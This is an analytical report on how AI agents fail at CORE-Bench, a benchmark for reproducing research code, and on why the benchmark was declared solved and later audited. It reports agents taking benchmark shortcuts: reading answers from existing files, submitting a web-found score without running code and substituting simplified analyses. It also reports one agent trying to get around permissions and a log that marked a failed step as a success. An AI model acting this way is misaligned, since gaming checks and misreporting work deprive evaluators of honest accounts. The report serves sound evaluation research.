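After step 4, the agent had good evidence that 0.14.4 was the wrong version. Siegel and colleagues explain that only version 0.6 supports the import, and credit the agent with realising that it might need an older release. But it hadn't identified which one. It searched the web for the class name and found the package's latest documentation, which didn't help with an old version.

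By step 60 of the log, the agent was looking for requirements.txt again. It came across NDlib, a different library for the same kind of simulation, and then tried several times to read the capsule's page on CodeOcean, which didn't load without JavaScript. Siegel and colleagues cite these attempts as a reason for stricter limits on what agents can do. But the agent may have been following the README, which gives that page as the first of two ways to run the code.

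Next, the agent wrote its own requirements.txt, which listed the current development code on GitHub for network-diffusion. That code was no closer to version 0.6 than the version the agent already had. The installation also hit a new error because the machine lacked system libraries for linear algebra that SciPy, a scientific computing package, needed. When the agent ran epidemic.py again, the script still couldn't import MultiSpreading.

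The agent then tried to inspect the package with the scaffold's built-in tool for running Python code. The tool reported that network_diffusion wasn't installed, although Python could find it in the terminal. CORE-Agent's prompt banned a similar tool because of this problem, but it didn't ban this one. In the last printed steps, the agent was looking up how to create a CodeOcean account. It reached its cost limit without finding the version.

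The version number the agent needed was on the package's PyPI page. PyPI's *Network Diffusion*, the page for a pre-release of 0.14.4, warns that the package's interface usually differs between versions. It also lists projects that use the package, with the version for each, including "Modelling coexisting spreading phenomena" with version 0.6. The agent had found the package on PyPI early on but apparently took only its name. The entry doesn't mention MultiSpreading, so even a careful reader would have had to recognise the study from this description or follow the link to its code.

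Version 0.6 might not have been enough either. The agent was using Python 3.10, not the 3.7 that Czuba and Bródka recommend, and old packages often don't install on newer versions of Python.

### What an error message leaves out

An agent can learn from an error message what is missing, but usually not which version would work. Python reports only that the installed package contains nothing called MultiSpreading, and the message would be the same whether the package's developers had removed it, renamed it or not written it yet. The agent has to work out the version from other sources, such as the documentation, the package's release history or the age of the study.

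The age of a study is often the easiest clue to which version it used. GitHub shows that Czuba and Bródka last changed their code in April 2022, so the version they used was probably out by then. An agent could look up the releases available at the time and try the latest first. Nothing in the printed steps suggests that CORE-Agent did this.

Trying package versions at random is impractical for all but the smallest programs. If a program needs five packages and each has ten releases, there are 100,000 combinations. Conflicts between packages make the search harder. When CORE-Agent installed network-diffusion, for example, pip reported a conflict with the version of NumPy, a numerical package that many others use. Changing NumPy to fix the conflict may break something else that was working.

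Sometimes an agent can fix a dependency error by switching to a slightly older version of a package. In a 2026 experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproduced papers from outside CORE-Bench with the help of an agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's scaffold Codex CLI. One script stopped before processing any data because version 3.9 of NLTK, a text-analysis package, crashed while loading. After hitting the error twice, the agent switched to version 3.8.1, which didn't crash and still had the function the script used. The agent knew what had gone wrong and which nearby version to try, whereas CORE-Agent had to get from 0.14.4 back to 0.6 without that knowledge.

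### Ignoring a working container

The mistake on capsule-8234136 was easier to avoid because the agent was working at the Medium level with a ready-made container. The agent, CORE-Agent with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, opened REPRODUCING.md, which explained how to reproduce the results with Docker, but then started installing the packages by hand.

This study did have a requirements.txt, but the installation failed at NumPy. The agent then tried to install NumPy 1.18.5 and failed again. That version came out in 2020, before Python 3.10, so if this run used Python 3.10 like the other one, pip would have found no prebuilt copy and had to build NumPy from source. A list of package versions doesn't help much if the agent installs the packages on the wrong version of Python. The supplied container would have avoided this problem.

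The agent next tried to install Matplotlib and failed because the machine lacked FreeType, the font library. It correctly installed the FreeType package needed for compiling, and Matplotlib then installed. But when the agent ran the study's main script, the script crashed because another package, joblib, was missing. AutoGPT's summary recorded that step as a "success", apparently because the command had run.

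By step 65, the agent was trying to fix an error about a module called src, which probably belonged to the study's own code. Four times in a row, it decided to change the import lines in a file called grapher.py, then opened the file without editing it. The run eventually failed because it had filled the model's context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

Every error the agent worked on arose because it decided to rebuild an environment it already had. Siegel and colleagues saw this mistake more often with weaker models, which were worse at following instructions.

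### Three ways to lose an R package

By 2026, agents ran into the same kinds of errors but got past many more. Nadgir and colleagues compared agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version of the Hard level with 39 tasks. They ran the same models in different scaffolds, so their results show where an obstacle stopped one agent but not another. The scaffolds were Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode and a newer CORE-Agent that no longer builds on AutoGPT. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

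Capsule-4252248 contains a drug study that combines several kinds of data. The agent must report the area under a precision–recall curve, a score for how well a method picks out correct matches. The code is in R and uses Bioconductor, a collection of R packages for biological data. Each Bioconductor release is built for a particular version of R, so a package from an old release may not work with newer versions of R.

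Opus 4.5 tried this task in three scaffolds and ran into different trouble each time.

In CORE-Agent, the agent couldn't load rJava, a package that lets R use Java, even after installing Java's development kit and reconfiguring R to find it. The agent gave up on the original analysis and wrote a simplified version that skipped preprocessing the data, and its answer was wrong.

Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, couldn't compile curl, an R package for downloads. The machine had the system library that curl depends on, but not its headers, the files that tell a compiler how to use a library. An agent that checks only for the library will find it, even though compilation fails. Linux distributions usually put headers in a separate package with a name ending in "-dev". In the run on capsule-8234136, GPT-4o-mini had solved the same kind of problem with FreeType by installing libfreetype6-dev. Opus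 4.5 instead wrote its own version of the study's analysis, with different preprocessing, and also got a wrong answer.

In OpenCode, the agent worked through the Bioconductor conflicts one at a time. It had to install an older version of BH, a package of C++ code that other R packages need for compiling. It also repaired parts of the study's code that no longer worked in R 4. Then it ran the whole analysis and got the right answer. This took 195 messages, compared with 128 in CORE-Agent and 180 in Claude Code.

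GPT-5.4, running in OpenCode, also couldn't install a Bioconductor package, but it found a shorter workaround. It noticed that the study needed the package only to define one class. R may need a class's definition to load data stored as an object of that class, so the agent wrote a small stand-in that defined only this one. After fixing the R 4 problems, it could load the data and run the full analysis, in 117 messages.

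The stand-in left out only package functions that the study didn't use, so it kept the calculation the same, while the simplified analyses changed it. Neither shortcut produced an error message, so the agents that simplified the analysis ended up with plausible numbers for a different question. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded much more often when they repaired the original code than when they rewrote it.

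An agent could get the software working and still give the wrong answer. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 calculated all four of the study's scores but reported the wrong one. Opus 4.6 calculated the correct value in three scaffolds, so the conflicts that stopped Opus 4.5 in two of those scaffolds could be resolved.

### Compiling a package that the task didn't need

An agent can also fail by trying to install software that its task doesn't need. On capsule-5136217, the agent has to recover a result about the sharing of political news from the study's Figure 3. Other parts of the code use bsts, an R package for analysing data over time, but Figure 3 doesn't need it. To install bsts, the agent may first have to compile another unneeded package, Boom, which is slow.

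| Scaffold and time limit | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, 5 hours | Passed. It copied the script, disabled the lines that load unavailable packages and ran only what the figure needed. | Passed. It found that bsts was unavailable, installed R afresh and ran only the scripts for the figure. |
| Claude Code, 45 minutes | Failed. It spent most of the run on packages and found the right answer, but ran out of time before finishing. | Passed. It traced the figure back to two scripts and ran those. |
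| OpenCode, 45 minutes | Failed. It compiled bsts, then ran out of time while processing the large dataset. | Failed. It tried to compile Boom, hit the time limit for single commands twice and then the limit for the task. |

In OpenCode, Opus 4.5 got the bsts package to work but still failed the task. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 finished in 63 messages without reaching the code that uses bsts, while Opus 4.5 used 262 and didn't finish. Opus 4.6 first checked which scripts produce the figure. Working backwards from the required result can save an agent from installing many of a study's packages.

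The scaffolds are harder to compare because their time limits differed. CORE-Agent had more than six times as long as the others, which gave it enough time for a few slow installations. We can't tell from these runs whether Opus 4.5 would also have passed in Claude Code with five hours.

Slow installations also cause trouble, because a compiler may print nothing for several minutes. In the experiment with human participants, agents sometimes mistook a slow installer for a frozen one. They recovered without help, but an agent that restarts a slow compilation can waste a lot of time.

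Leaving out code is also risky, as with the random seed in the Colombian study, so an agent has to identify what it is leaving out. Opus 4.6 did this by tracing the figure to its scripts. It is much riskier to delete every line that causes an error and assume the rest still gives the published result.

### When the whole language is too new

Some code needs an older version of Python or R itself, so an agent can spend an hour repairing packages one by one and still not get the code to run.

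In the experiment with human participants, for example, the agent had to reproduce a result from CheckList, a method for testing language models. It had to rebuild an older set of Python software before it could load the paper's saved tests. The code for a study of the French yellow vests movement kept failing in a current version of R, so the agent had to go back to R 4.0.3.

In one session, the code crashed with what looked like a difficult bug. It had exhausted the C stack, memory R uses to run functions. The agent eventually stopped and suggested the older R version given in the README. The person approved the change, and it worked. The evaluator of apparently the same session said that following the README from the start would have saved over half an hour.

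Newer software can also change a result without causing an error, so the agent gets no warning. On capsule-2675546, the code ran in Python 3.12 with newer libraries but gave a different answer than in Python 3.6, which the paper's original runs had used. The question asks for one point on a curve, and the benchmark's answer came from the old software, so an agent could fail even if it ran the code without an error and read the curve correctly.

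Nadgir and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the task, and it is hard to blame the agent. Reproducing the result would require rebuilding the original environment, but without the Dockerfile, an agent that sees no error has little reason to look for Python 3.6.

### Fixed paths and missing folders

On capsule-1175539, the agent must find which study group had the highest median cardiac concentricity, a measurement of the heart. The script contains absolute paths, which give a file's full location on the computer. These probably worked on CodeOcean, where every capsule's data and results folders are in the same place, but the files were somewhere else on the benchmark's machines.

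GPT-5.4 passed this task in Codex CLI, but slowly. It first tried to make the expected locations available, but it didn't have permission. After failing to get around the restriction, it changed the paths in the script to put the input and output folders inside its working directory, then ran the original script. In OpenCode, the same model installed the dependencies with administrator rights, ran the script and calculated the group medians directly in R.

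In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 failed after eight messages. Some of the symbolic links in its folder were out of date. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location, and it stops working if someone moves or deletes its target. The agent also missed the script because it didn't search one folder further down. Instead, it took the wrong group's name from the text of a finished notebook that used a different dataset.

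Nadgir and colleagues also write that CORE-Agent's output format caused this failure by ending the run before the agent had started the R analysis. Both explanations may be true, since an agent that stops after eight messages has had little chance to notice that its search was too shallow. In either case, the agent could have solved the task with the files it had.

### A path that was too long

The task in capsule-0851068 is to report the accuracy score of a model built with PyTorch, a package for training neural networks. To save time, the program starts 16 helper processes that load data while the main process does the calculations. The processes exchange data through sockets, which are connections between programs. On Linux, this kind of socket has an address that looks like a file path and must fit into 108 bytes.

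One byte holds one character in ordinary English text, so six nested folders with 20-character names already make a path of 126 bytes, including the slashes. The benchmark had put the agent's files in such a deep folder that the socket's path was too long, and PyTorch crashed when it tried to start the helpers. A researcher who saved the same code in a folder with a short path wouldn't have had this problem.

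GPT-5.4 found the cause in both Codex CLI and OpenCode. It set the number of helpers to zero, so the main process loaded the data itself and didn't need the sockets. This can slow the program but doesn't change the model. Both runs passed. Opus 4.6 made the same change in OpenCode and finished in 35 messages. In Claude Code, it also fixed the problem and calculated the right score, but the 45 minutes ran out before it submitted the answer.

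On this task, CORE-Agent also had data links that pointed to a folder from a different agent's run, so the input folder appeared empty. Opus 4.6 noticed this, deleted the links and made new ones to the correct folder. It then reduced the number of helpers to zero before the socket error could occur.

GPT-5.4 found the same empty folder, searched the web for the paper's results, and submitted a score from a different experiment in the paper. Even the right score would have been a poor answer, because the agent hadn't run anything.

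### Whose fault was it?

The old links on capsules 1175539 and 0851068 and the overly long path came from the software and machines that Nadgir and colleagues used to run the agents, not from the papers. To tell such faults from faults in a paper's code, we can ask whether a researcher would encounter them after downloading the code to an ordinary computer.

A human researcher rerunning the code might well run into the same Bioconductor conflicts and problems with R 4. If requirements.txt was missing, she would also have to find version 0.6 of network-diffusion. No change to the agent would fix some of these faults, such as a dataset's web address that no longer works. But the researcher would not find links to another agent's folder, and no harness would stop her after 45 minutes.

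Other failures result from problems with both the capsule and the test machine. The absolute paths in capsule-1175539 would cause problems for anyone who moved the code off CodeOcean, but an ordinary user could probably create the folders that the script expects. The agent in Codex CLI couldn't, because of the permissions on its machine. On capsule-4252248, curl failed because the test machine lacked some headers, which many researchers' machines would also lack.

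When an agent can't resolve a paper's dependencies, its failure is evidence about its ability to reproduce research. A bad link that someone left in the agent's folder can also lower the score, but that problem would disappear in ordinary use. Such differences in the test setup also affect comparisons between scaffolds, because in these examples the old links appear only in CORE-Agent's runs, while the three other scaffolds had the shorter time limit.

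We can still learn how an agent handles surprises from faults in the test setup. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found an empty input folder in CORE-Agent, but only one of them checked why it was empty. A researcher with a broken download would want an agent that checks. But these faults shouldn't count as evidence that the paper's code is hard to run.

The table lists each recorded failure with the repair that worked, except in the first, second and last rows. No printed run shows the agent making those repairs, so the last column gives a remedy inferred from the cause.

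| Symptom | Cause | Response that failed | Response that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python can't import MultiSpreading (8807709). | The code needs version 0.6 of a package, and the agent installed 0.14.4. | Searching for the class name and installing the newest code | Find the version that the study used and install it with a suitable Python. |
| NumPy won't install (8234136). | The version is probably too old for the agent's Python. | Installing packages one by one | Use the container supplied with the task. |
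| R packages won't install or load (4252248). | Bioconductor versions conflict, or system files are missing. | Rewriting the analysis with different or no preprocessing | Install older versions or replace only the missing class, then run the original analysis. |
| bsts is unavailable or slow to compile (5136217). | Other parts of the study use it, but the figure doesn't. | Compiling it or its dependency Boom | Trace the figure to its scripts and run only those. |
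| The script can't use its folders (1175539). | The paths are absolute, and the agent lacks permission to use those locations. | Trying to get around the permissions | Change the input and output paths to the working directory. |
| The input folder is empty (0851068). | The test apparatus left links to another run's folder. | Taking a score from the web | Delete the links and make new ones to the data. |
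| PyTorch crashes when it starts its helpers (0851068). | The test apparatus used a folder so deep that the socket path exceeds 108 bytes. | None recorded, though one agent made the repair and ran out of time | Set the number of helpers to zero. |
| The code runs but gives a different answer (2675546). | Python and its libraries are newer than the paper's. | Accepting the result because there was no error | Run the code in the paper's original Python version. |

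## Why was CORE-Bench declared solved in December 2025?

On 3 December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's authors, announced that an agent had scored 95% on CORE-Bench Hard and that his team now considered it solved. A week earlier, the team's best score was 51%. In the announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, he explains that a better scaffold raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading by hand raised it to 95%.

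| Date | Model and scaffold | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o in the first CORE-Agent | 21.5% | 29 in 135 attempts |
| By autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 in the second CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 23 of 45 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| December 2025 | The same run, regraded by hand | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

### From 21% to 51%

The first jump is hard to interpret because the models and the agent program both changed. For HAL, the team replaced the AutoGPT-based CORE-Agent with a new program of the same name, built on smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, which made it easy to swap models. *CORE-Agent*, HAL's page on the new program, lists results for 24 models and settings, but GPT-4o isn't among them, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the 30-point gain.

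The agents could also spend more. Opus 4.1's run cost $412, or about $9 per task, so on some tasks it must have gone past the $4 limit of 2024. (HAL calculates costs without the discount that companies give for reusing text a model has already processed.)

Newer models didn't always do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 36% with the new CORE-Agent, while GPT-5, released in August, scored 27%. That same month, Kapoor reported on HAL's updates page, *Insights*, that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had scored 18% and OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS 11%. When the team tested Opus 4.5 in late November, it scored 42%, nine points below the older Opus 4.1.

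Each of these scores comes from a single run, so a difference of a few points may mean very little. Opus 4.1 scored 51% without extended reasoning and 42% with it, a difference of four tasks. The record before December might have been somewhat lower or higher on a second run.

### Carlini's submission

A few days after the team published Opus 4.5's score of 42%, the machine learning security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote to say he had run the same model in Claude Code and got a much higher score. The team spent three days checking his results. Under the original automatic grading, Opus 4.5 solved 35 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, compared with 19 in CORE-Agent.

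The run also cost only $87, or about $1.94 per task, according to *Claude Code*, HAL's page on Carlini's scaffold. That is about a third less than CORE-Agent with GPT-4o cost in 2024.

Carlini submitted results for three more models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47%, compared with 44% and 33% for their better settings in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.1 scored lower in Claude Code, with 42% compared with 51% in CORE-Agent. But it also scored 42% in CORE-Agent with extended reasoning, so its higher score in the older scaffold could easily be due to chance.

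The submission was awkward for HAL because it showed that the choice of scaffold could change which model scored higher. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had complained in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that developers rarely test models under the same conditions, and they ran many models in the same scaffolds to make the comparison fair. Opus 4.5 scored lower than its predecessor in CORE-Agent but led it by 16 tasks in Claude Code. Kapoor admitted that the team had assumed model and scaffold were less closely connected, and that they didn't know why the gap was so large.

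### What the graders had got wrong

Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had failed ten tasks, but Carlini noticed that some of its rejected answers looked right. The team reviewed the responses by hand and found two kinds of grading error.

The first involved floating-point numbers, the form in which computers usually store decimals. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so it rounds results slightly. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. The rounding can depend on the order in which numbers are added, and a different processor or library version can change the last digits of a long calculation. These differences have no scientific meaning, but the grader allowed no margin when the team's own runs had all agreed, so a difference in the sixteenth digit could fail a task.

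The team later fixed this in the grading script. The new rule, described by Nadgir and colleagues, widens the accepted range at both ends by the default tolerance of NumPy's function for comparing numbers. That tolerance is 10⁻⁸ plus 10⁻⁵ times the size of the number. For an answer of 0.72, it is about 0.000007, far too small to make the script accept a wrong result.

The second kind of mistake came from vague questions. An agent could read a question sensibly, do the work and still give an answer the team hadn't expected. Kapoor's announcement has no examples, but the later fixes include several of this type:

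- One study's output contains three p-values that fit the question. The new script accepts all three.
- Another question asks for the colour of the line with the highest activation, but two plots show that measurement in different colours.
- In the drug study with the Bioconductor conflicts, a score appears unrounded in the plot's title and rounded to three places in its legend.

These cases need more judgement than the floating-point errors. An agent clearly shouldn't fail over the sixteenth digit, but someone has to decide whether an unexpected reading of a question is reasonable. In December, the benchmark's own team made those decisions, already knowing which agent had given the answers. Kapoor doesn't say how many of the regraded tasks were of each kind.

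Together, the two problems affected eight tasks, and the team marked Opus 4.5's answers to all eight as correct. They also removed a ninth task, whose code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. The task presumably worked when they built the benchmark.

Nobody noticed the grading errors for more than a year. Kapoor's explanation is that the best agents scored only about 20% when the team designed the grading. An agent that can't install a paper's packages never gets far enough to report a correct number and have it marked wrong for an extra digit. Once an agent can run most of the code, grading errors account for a larger share of its remaining failures. Kapoor estimates that automatic grading was good enough for scores of up to about 80% and that the last 20% needed manual grading.

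### The numbers don't quite add up

Kapoor reports two remaining failures, which matches the leaderboard's 95.5%, or 42 out of 44. But the agent began with 35 passes and ten failures. If the team had removed one failed task and turned eight other failures into passes, only one failure would remain and the score would be 43 out of 44, or 97.7%.

One possible explanation is that the grader had already passed one of the eight tasks, so the regrading added only seven. Another is that the removed task was among the 35 passes, which would leave 34 passes out of 44, and adding eight gives 42. The second explanation would be embarrassing, because the agent would have passed a task that Kapoor calls impossible to reproduce. Either way, the discrepancy is a single task, and the team published the lower of the two scores.

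### Could regrading have lowered the score?

The most serious objection to the 95% figure is that the manual checks Kapoor describes could only raise the score, because they were of answers the grader had rejected. If the grader had also accepted answers the agent hadn't earned, such as a number it had found in an old output file, these checks would have missed them.

Kapoor himself mentions a case of this kind when he compares the errors with those in other benchmarks, including TauBench, a set of customer service tasks whose grader counted empty responses as successes. His team also knew that agents could cheat, having reported two months earlier that they sometimes looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving its tasks.

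The objection is a reason to doubt the 95% score, but a few undeserved passes would not change it much. If two of the 42 passes were undeserved, the score would fall to 91%. The agent would look much less impressive if the score fell below 80%, but that would take seven undeserved passes, or one in six.

A bigger problem is that only Opus 4.5 in Claude Code has a manually validated score on *CORE-Bench Hard*. Every other agent on the leaderboard still has its score from the old grader, although some may have lost points unfairly on the same eight tasks. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code solved 28 tasks, or 62%. If it lost all eight unfairly, its corrected score could be as high as about 82%. It is therefore fairer to compare the two agents' scores from the old grader, 78% and 62%, than to compare Opus 4.5's validated 95% with Sonnet 4.5's 62%.

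The same goes for progress since 2024. Even if CORE-Agent with GPT-4o had given a valid answer to all eight tasks in every run and been wrongly failed on each, its corrected score would have been only about 40%. It often couldn't get the code running, so the correction would surely be much smaller. Comparing 21% with 78% avoids the question, since both scores come from automatic grading.

To answer the objection, the team would have to regrade every agent under the corrected rules and check the passes as carefully as the failures. Ideally, the people judging unclear answers wouldn't know which agent gave them. Nadgir and colleagues checked both passes and failures for the audit they published in June 2026. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7% on the resulting corrected benchmark.

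### What Kapoor meant by "solved"

Kapoor called the benchmark solved because the agent had failed only two tasks, which left hardly any room to measure improvement. He writes that in those tasks the agent didn't resolve package dependencies and didn't identify the relevant results.

The team had also decided in advance to move on to a new set of papers once an agent reached 80%. The agent's automatic score was one task short of that, so correcting a single floating-point error would have been enough to reach it. The decision to move on is easier to defend than the 95% score because it doesn't depend on the more debatable corrections.

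But Kapoor's own phrase "proof of concept" describes the result better than the "solved" in his title. The result came from one run of one agent. It succeeded on 42 of 44 tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% for its success rate on similar tasks. A repeat might also have gone differently on some tasks, as repeats did in 2024. No other combination of model and scaffold on the leaderboard had passed 62% at the time, and Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent solved 42% of the tasks under the old grading.

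He also acknowledged that real reproductions may be harder, because the benchmark limits running time to 45 minutes and asks for only a few of a paper's results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) adds that taking papers from CodeOcean favours projects that were already reproducible.

He also warned that changing the grading makes scores from different years harder to compare, because they no longer measure quite the same thing. Fixing a benchmark's errors is still clearly better than leaving them in. Changes to the internet can also make scores harder to compare. If more websites add tests to keep out bots, a task that requires a download will be harder than it was a year before.

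### What happened to the private test set?

Kapoor promised to open a second set of tasks that the team had kept private since they developed the benchmark. The papers in it were public, but nobody outside the team knew which ones they were. Keeping the tasks private prevents developers from adapting an agent to them, which they can do even without meaning to by repeatedly correcting its mistakes on the same tasks. Siegel and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that public repositories would supply new tasks if the old ones became too easy.

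The private set most likely became CORE-Bench OOD, which the team released with the audit in June 2026. Nadgir and colleagues say they started from 30 tasks "written at the same time as CORE-Bench Hard", which fits Kapoor's description. The identification is an inference from the timing.

If it is correct, the private set needed a lot of repair before use. The team ran agents on the 30 tasks, read the logs, then removed 12 tasks, edited eight and added six, which left 24. Further runs exposed more errors, and the team removed another five, leaving 19. At least two in five of the original tasks were therefore unusable. If the team had run Opus 4.5 on the unrepaired set in December and published the score, it would have had the same problems as the 78%.

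Ten of the tasks in the final set come from engineering and five from physics, fields that the original benchmark didn't cover. A good score would be evidence that an agent can handle both new papers and new fields. But if an agent did badly, we couldn't tell whether it had been adapted too closely to the old tasks or was worse in the new fields.

Kapoor also announced plans to test agents on real papers at a large scale. The team's later experiment with human participants covered only 20.

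### Is AI research being automated?

The 95% score was soon cited in a broader argument about automating AI research. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes both Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, published *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He based this on rising scores across many benchmarks, and CORE-Bench is his first example under the heading "Implementing entire scientific papers and doing the experiments". He cites the rise from 21.5% to 95.5% and the declaration that the benchmark was solved. The technology news site The Decoder repeated the figure in a section of its report on the essay headed "Core research skills are mostly covered".

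Clark doesn't mention that the 95.5% came from regrading by hand, but he warns at the start that every benchmark has flaws and that he cares about the overall trend. This is a fair defence as far as the regrading goes, because a rise from 21% to 78% would support his trend almost as well.

Averaging over many benchmarks can reduce the effect of noisy scores, but it doesn't fix the heading, because CORE-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can implement a paper. A researcher implementing a paper reads its description of a method and writes the program, whereas an agent on CORE-Bench starts with the finished program. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the agent could have written the code. Clark's readers can work out the difference, since he quotes HAL's description of the task, which says that the agent is given the paper's repository.

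The score supports the narrower claim that, by December 2025, at least one agent could get other people's code running for most of the papers in the benchmark. That can save AI researchers time, but choosing what to investigate and designing experiments are separate tasks.

The Princeton team made a similar distinction in summer 2026, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that benchmark scores don't generally show that AI can automate research, because most such benchmarks use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, whereas a researcher often can't tell for a long time whether an idea is working.

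To test this, the team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. The team gave agents these questions, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model fees. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They also abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

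Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading something an AI had written, and they may have preferred their own approach.

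## Do the high scores show that agents reran the research?

The manual checks behind the 95% score covered only answers the grader had rejected, so an agent could have passed some tasks by finding the answer without running the paper's code. In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues published an audit of both accepted and rejected answers. They found an error or a shortcut in 31 of the 45 Hard tasks. After they repaired the benchmark, the best agents still scored between 97% and 100%.

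Four of the audit's authors, including Siegel and Kapoor, had built the original benchmark, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. But they also argue that researchers should keep using a benchmark after scores reach the ceiling, and that case is easier to make if the repaired version works well.

### How the team read the logs

An agent's log records the commands it ran and the files it opened, so a reader can usually tell where an answer came from. Reading hundreds of logs takes a long time, however. The team used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce in which a language model searches logs for behaviour that the user describes. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did the searching, with instructions that depended on the grade:

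- If the grader had marked a task wrong, had the agent in fact done the work and given a defensible answer?
- If the grader had marked it correct, had the agent failed to reproduce the paper properly, or got the final calculation wrong?
- Whatever the grade, could the agent have read the answer in a file that existed before it ran anything, or got it from such a file by a trivial step like counting rows?

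Team members then read the logs of all failed tasks and every task Docent flagged. If Docent did not flag a shortcut in a successful run, a person may never have read that log.

The team decided what to do with each task by comparing the grade with the log:

| Grade | What the agent did | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It reran the code and calculated the answer properly. | Keep the task. |
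| Correct | It ran only the part it needed, or wrote its own script, and calculated the answer properly. | Keep the task. |
| Correct | It guessed, or took the answer from an existing file. | Remove the task. |
| Wrong | It reran the code and calculated the answer properly. | Edit the task or the grading. |
| Wrong | It made a mistake in running the code, calculating the answer or reporting it. | Keep the task. |
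| Wrong | It needed data or software that is no longer available. | Remove the task. |

The team didn't apply the third row strictly. They found shortcuts in 20 tasks but removed only 16 tasks in all, so at least four of those 20 stayed in the benchmark after the team changed or dropped the affected question.

When an agent passed by taking a shortcut, the task was changed, but the agent kept its passing grade. The change makes it harder to pass future runs without doing the work, but the grader still checks only the final answers.

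### Fifteen tasks with errors

| Error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the key contains the lowest. |
| Faulty question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset but doesn't identify the dataset. |
| Grading error | 7 | An accuracy appears unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure, and the grader accepts only the rounded one. |
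| Unsolvable task | 4 | The code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. |

Most of these errors lower the scores of agents that do the work properly. The team had already found problems in nine tasks during the December regrading, so the audit added about six. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute a 17% underestimate of Opus 4.5's ability to overly strict intervals. That is roughly the gap between its scores of 78% and 95%, but strict intervals can't explain the whole gap, because the team also accepted new readings of vague questions and dropped a task.

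The four unsolvable tasks cast some doubt on the 95%. In December, the team removed one task as impossible and reported that Opus 4.5 had failed two of the other 44. At least three of the four unsolvable tasks were among those 44, so the agent must have passed at least one of them. That task may have been solvable in December if, for example, a dataset it needed disappeared before June. The agent may also have passed by luck, since the audit's unsolvable category includes tasks whose results vary unpredictably. Or it may have found the answer in an existing file, since four of the 15 tasks with errors also had shortcuts.

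In capsule-5801588, for example, an unpredictable result got past the original checks. Agents had to identify which line in a plot is highest at iteration 10. The team had run the code three times and got the same answer each time. Later, the grader failed several agents on this task although their logs contained no apparent mistake, so the team ran the script twice more and found that the answer could change. Three runs are too few to catch this reliably. If a program gives a different answer one time in five, three runs will still agree about half the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52).

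It is less clear whether capsule-2675546, whose answer depends on the Python version, is flawed. Nadgir and colleagues list it among the benchmark's flaws, but the Hard level is meant to test whether an agent can rebuild a suitable environment, and published code does sometimes give different results under newer software without warning. Naming the required Python version in the question would be fair to the agent and would still test whether it can set up that environment. If the team drops such tasks instead of fixing them, the benchmark will not cover a kind of failure that researchers need to know about.

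For v1.1, the team also fixed some narrower grading problems. The script now accepts an unrounded result where the answer key is rounded, and it no longer fails an agent for writing true as a logical value instead of as text. In one task, a patient group has different names in the figure and the data, and the script now accepts both.

### Twenty tasks with a shortcut

Even without the results folder, a capsule can contain some of its own answers. Authors may leave a finished report among their files, and notebooks, which mix code with text, usually keep the output of their last run. An agent that finds the right number in these files can answer without installing anything.

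The Princeton researchers had probably seen this before they declared the benchmark solved. In October 2025, Kapoor and colleagues reported using Docent on the logs of CORE-Bench and three other benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues cite that work, among other studies, when describing agents that reproduced figures by reading markdown files (text documents with simple formatting) instead of running scripts. The description fits CORE-Bench, though they don't name the benchmark.

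An agent can also infer some answers from the code without running it. One question, on capsule-9670283, asks for the label of the blue line in the final plot. Matplotlib draws the first line in blue unless the author chooses another colour, so if the script draws a line called "training" and then one called "validation", an agent can work out that "training" is blue. Siegel and colleagues built a safeguard against guessing into every task, but it only stops agents from picking labels at random and doesn't prevent them from getting the answer by reading the plotting code.

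For capsule-3262218, the agent must report how many counter-arguments researchers made about methods when defending an original study that a replication had contradicted. The capsule contains a CSV file with a column called methodsCounter. The answer is the number of rows in which that column is TRUE, which one short command can count.

The answer is correct, and getting it this way would be sensible for a researcher who needed only that number. But this is a poor test of whether an agent can rerun the code, because an agent that couldn't install a single package would pass.

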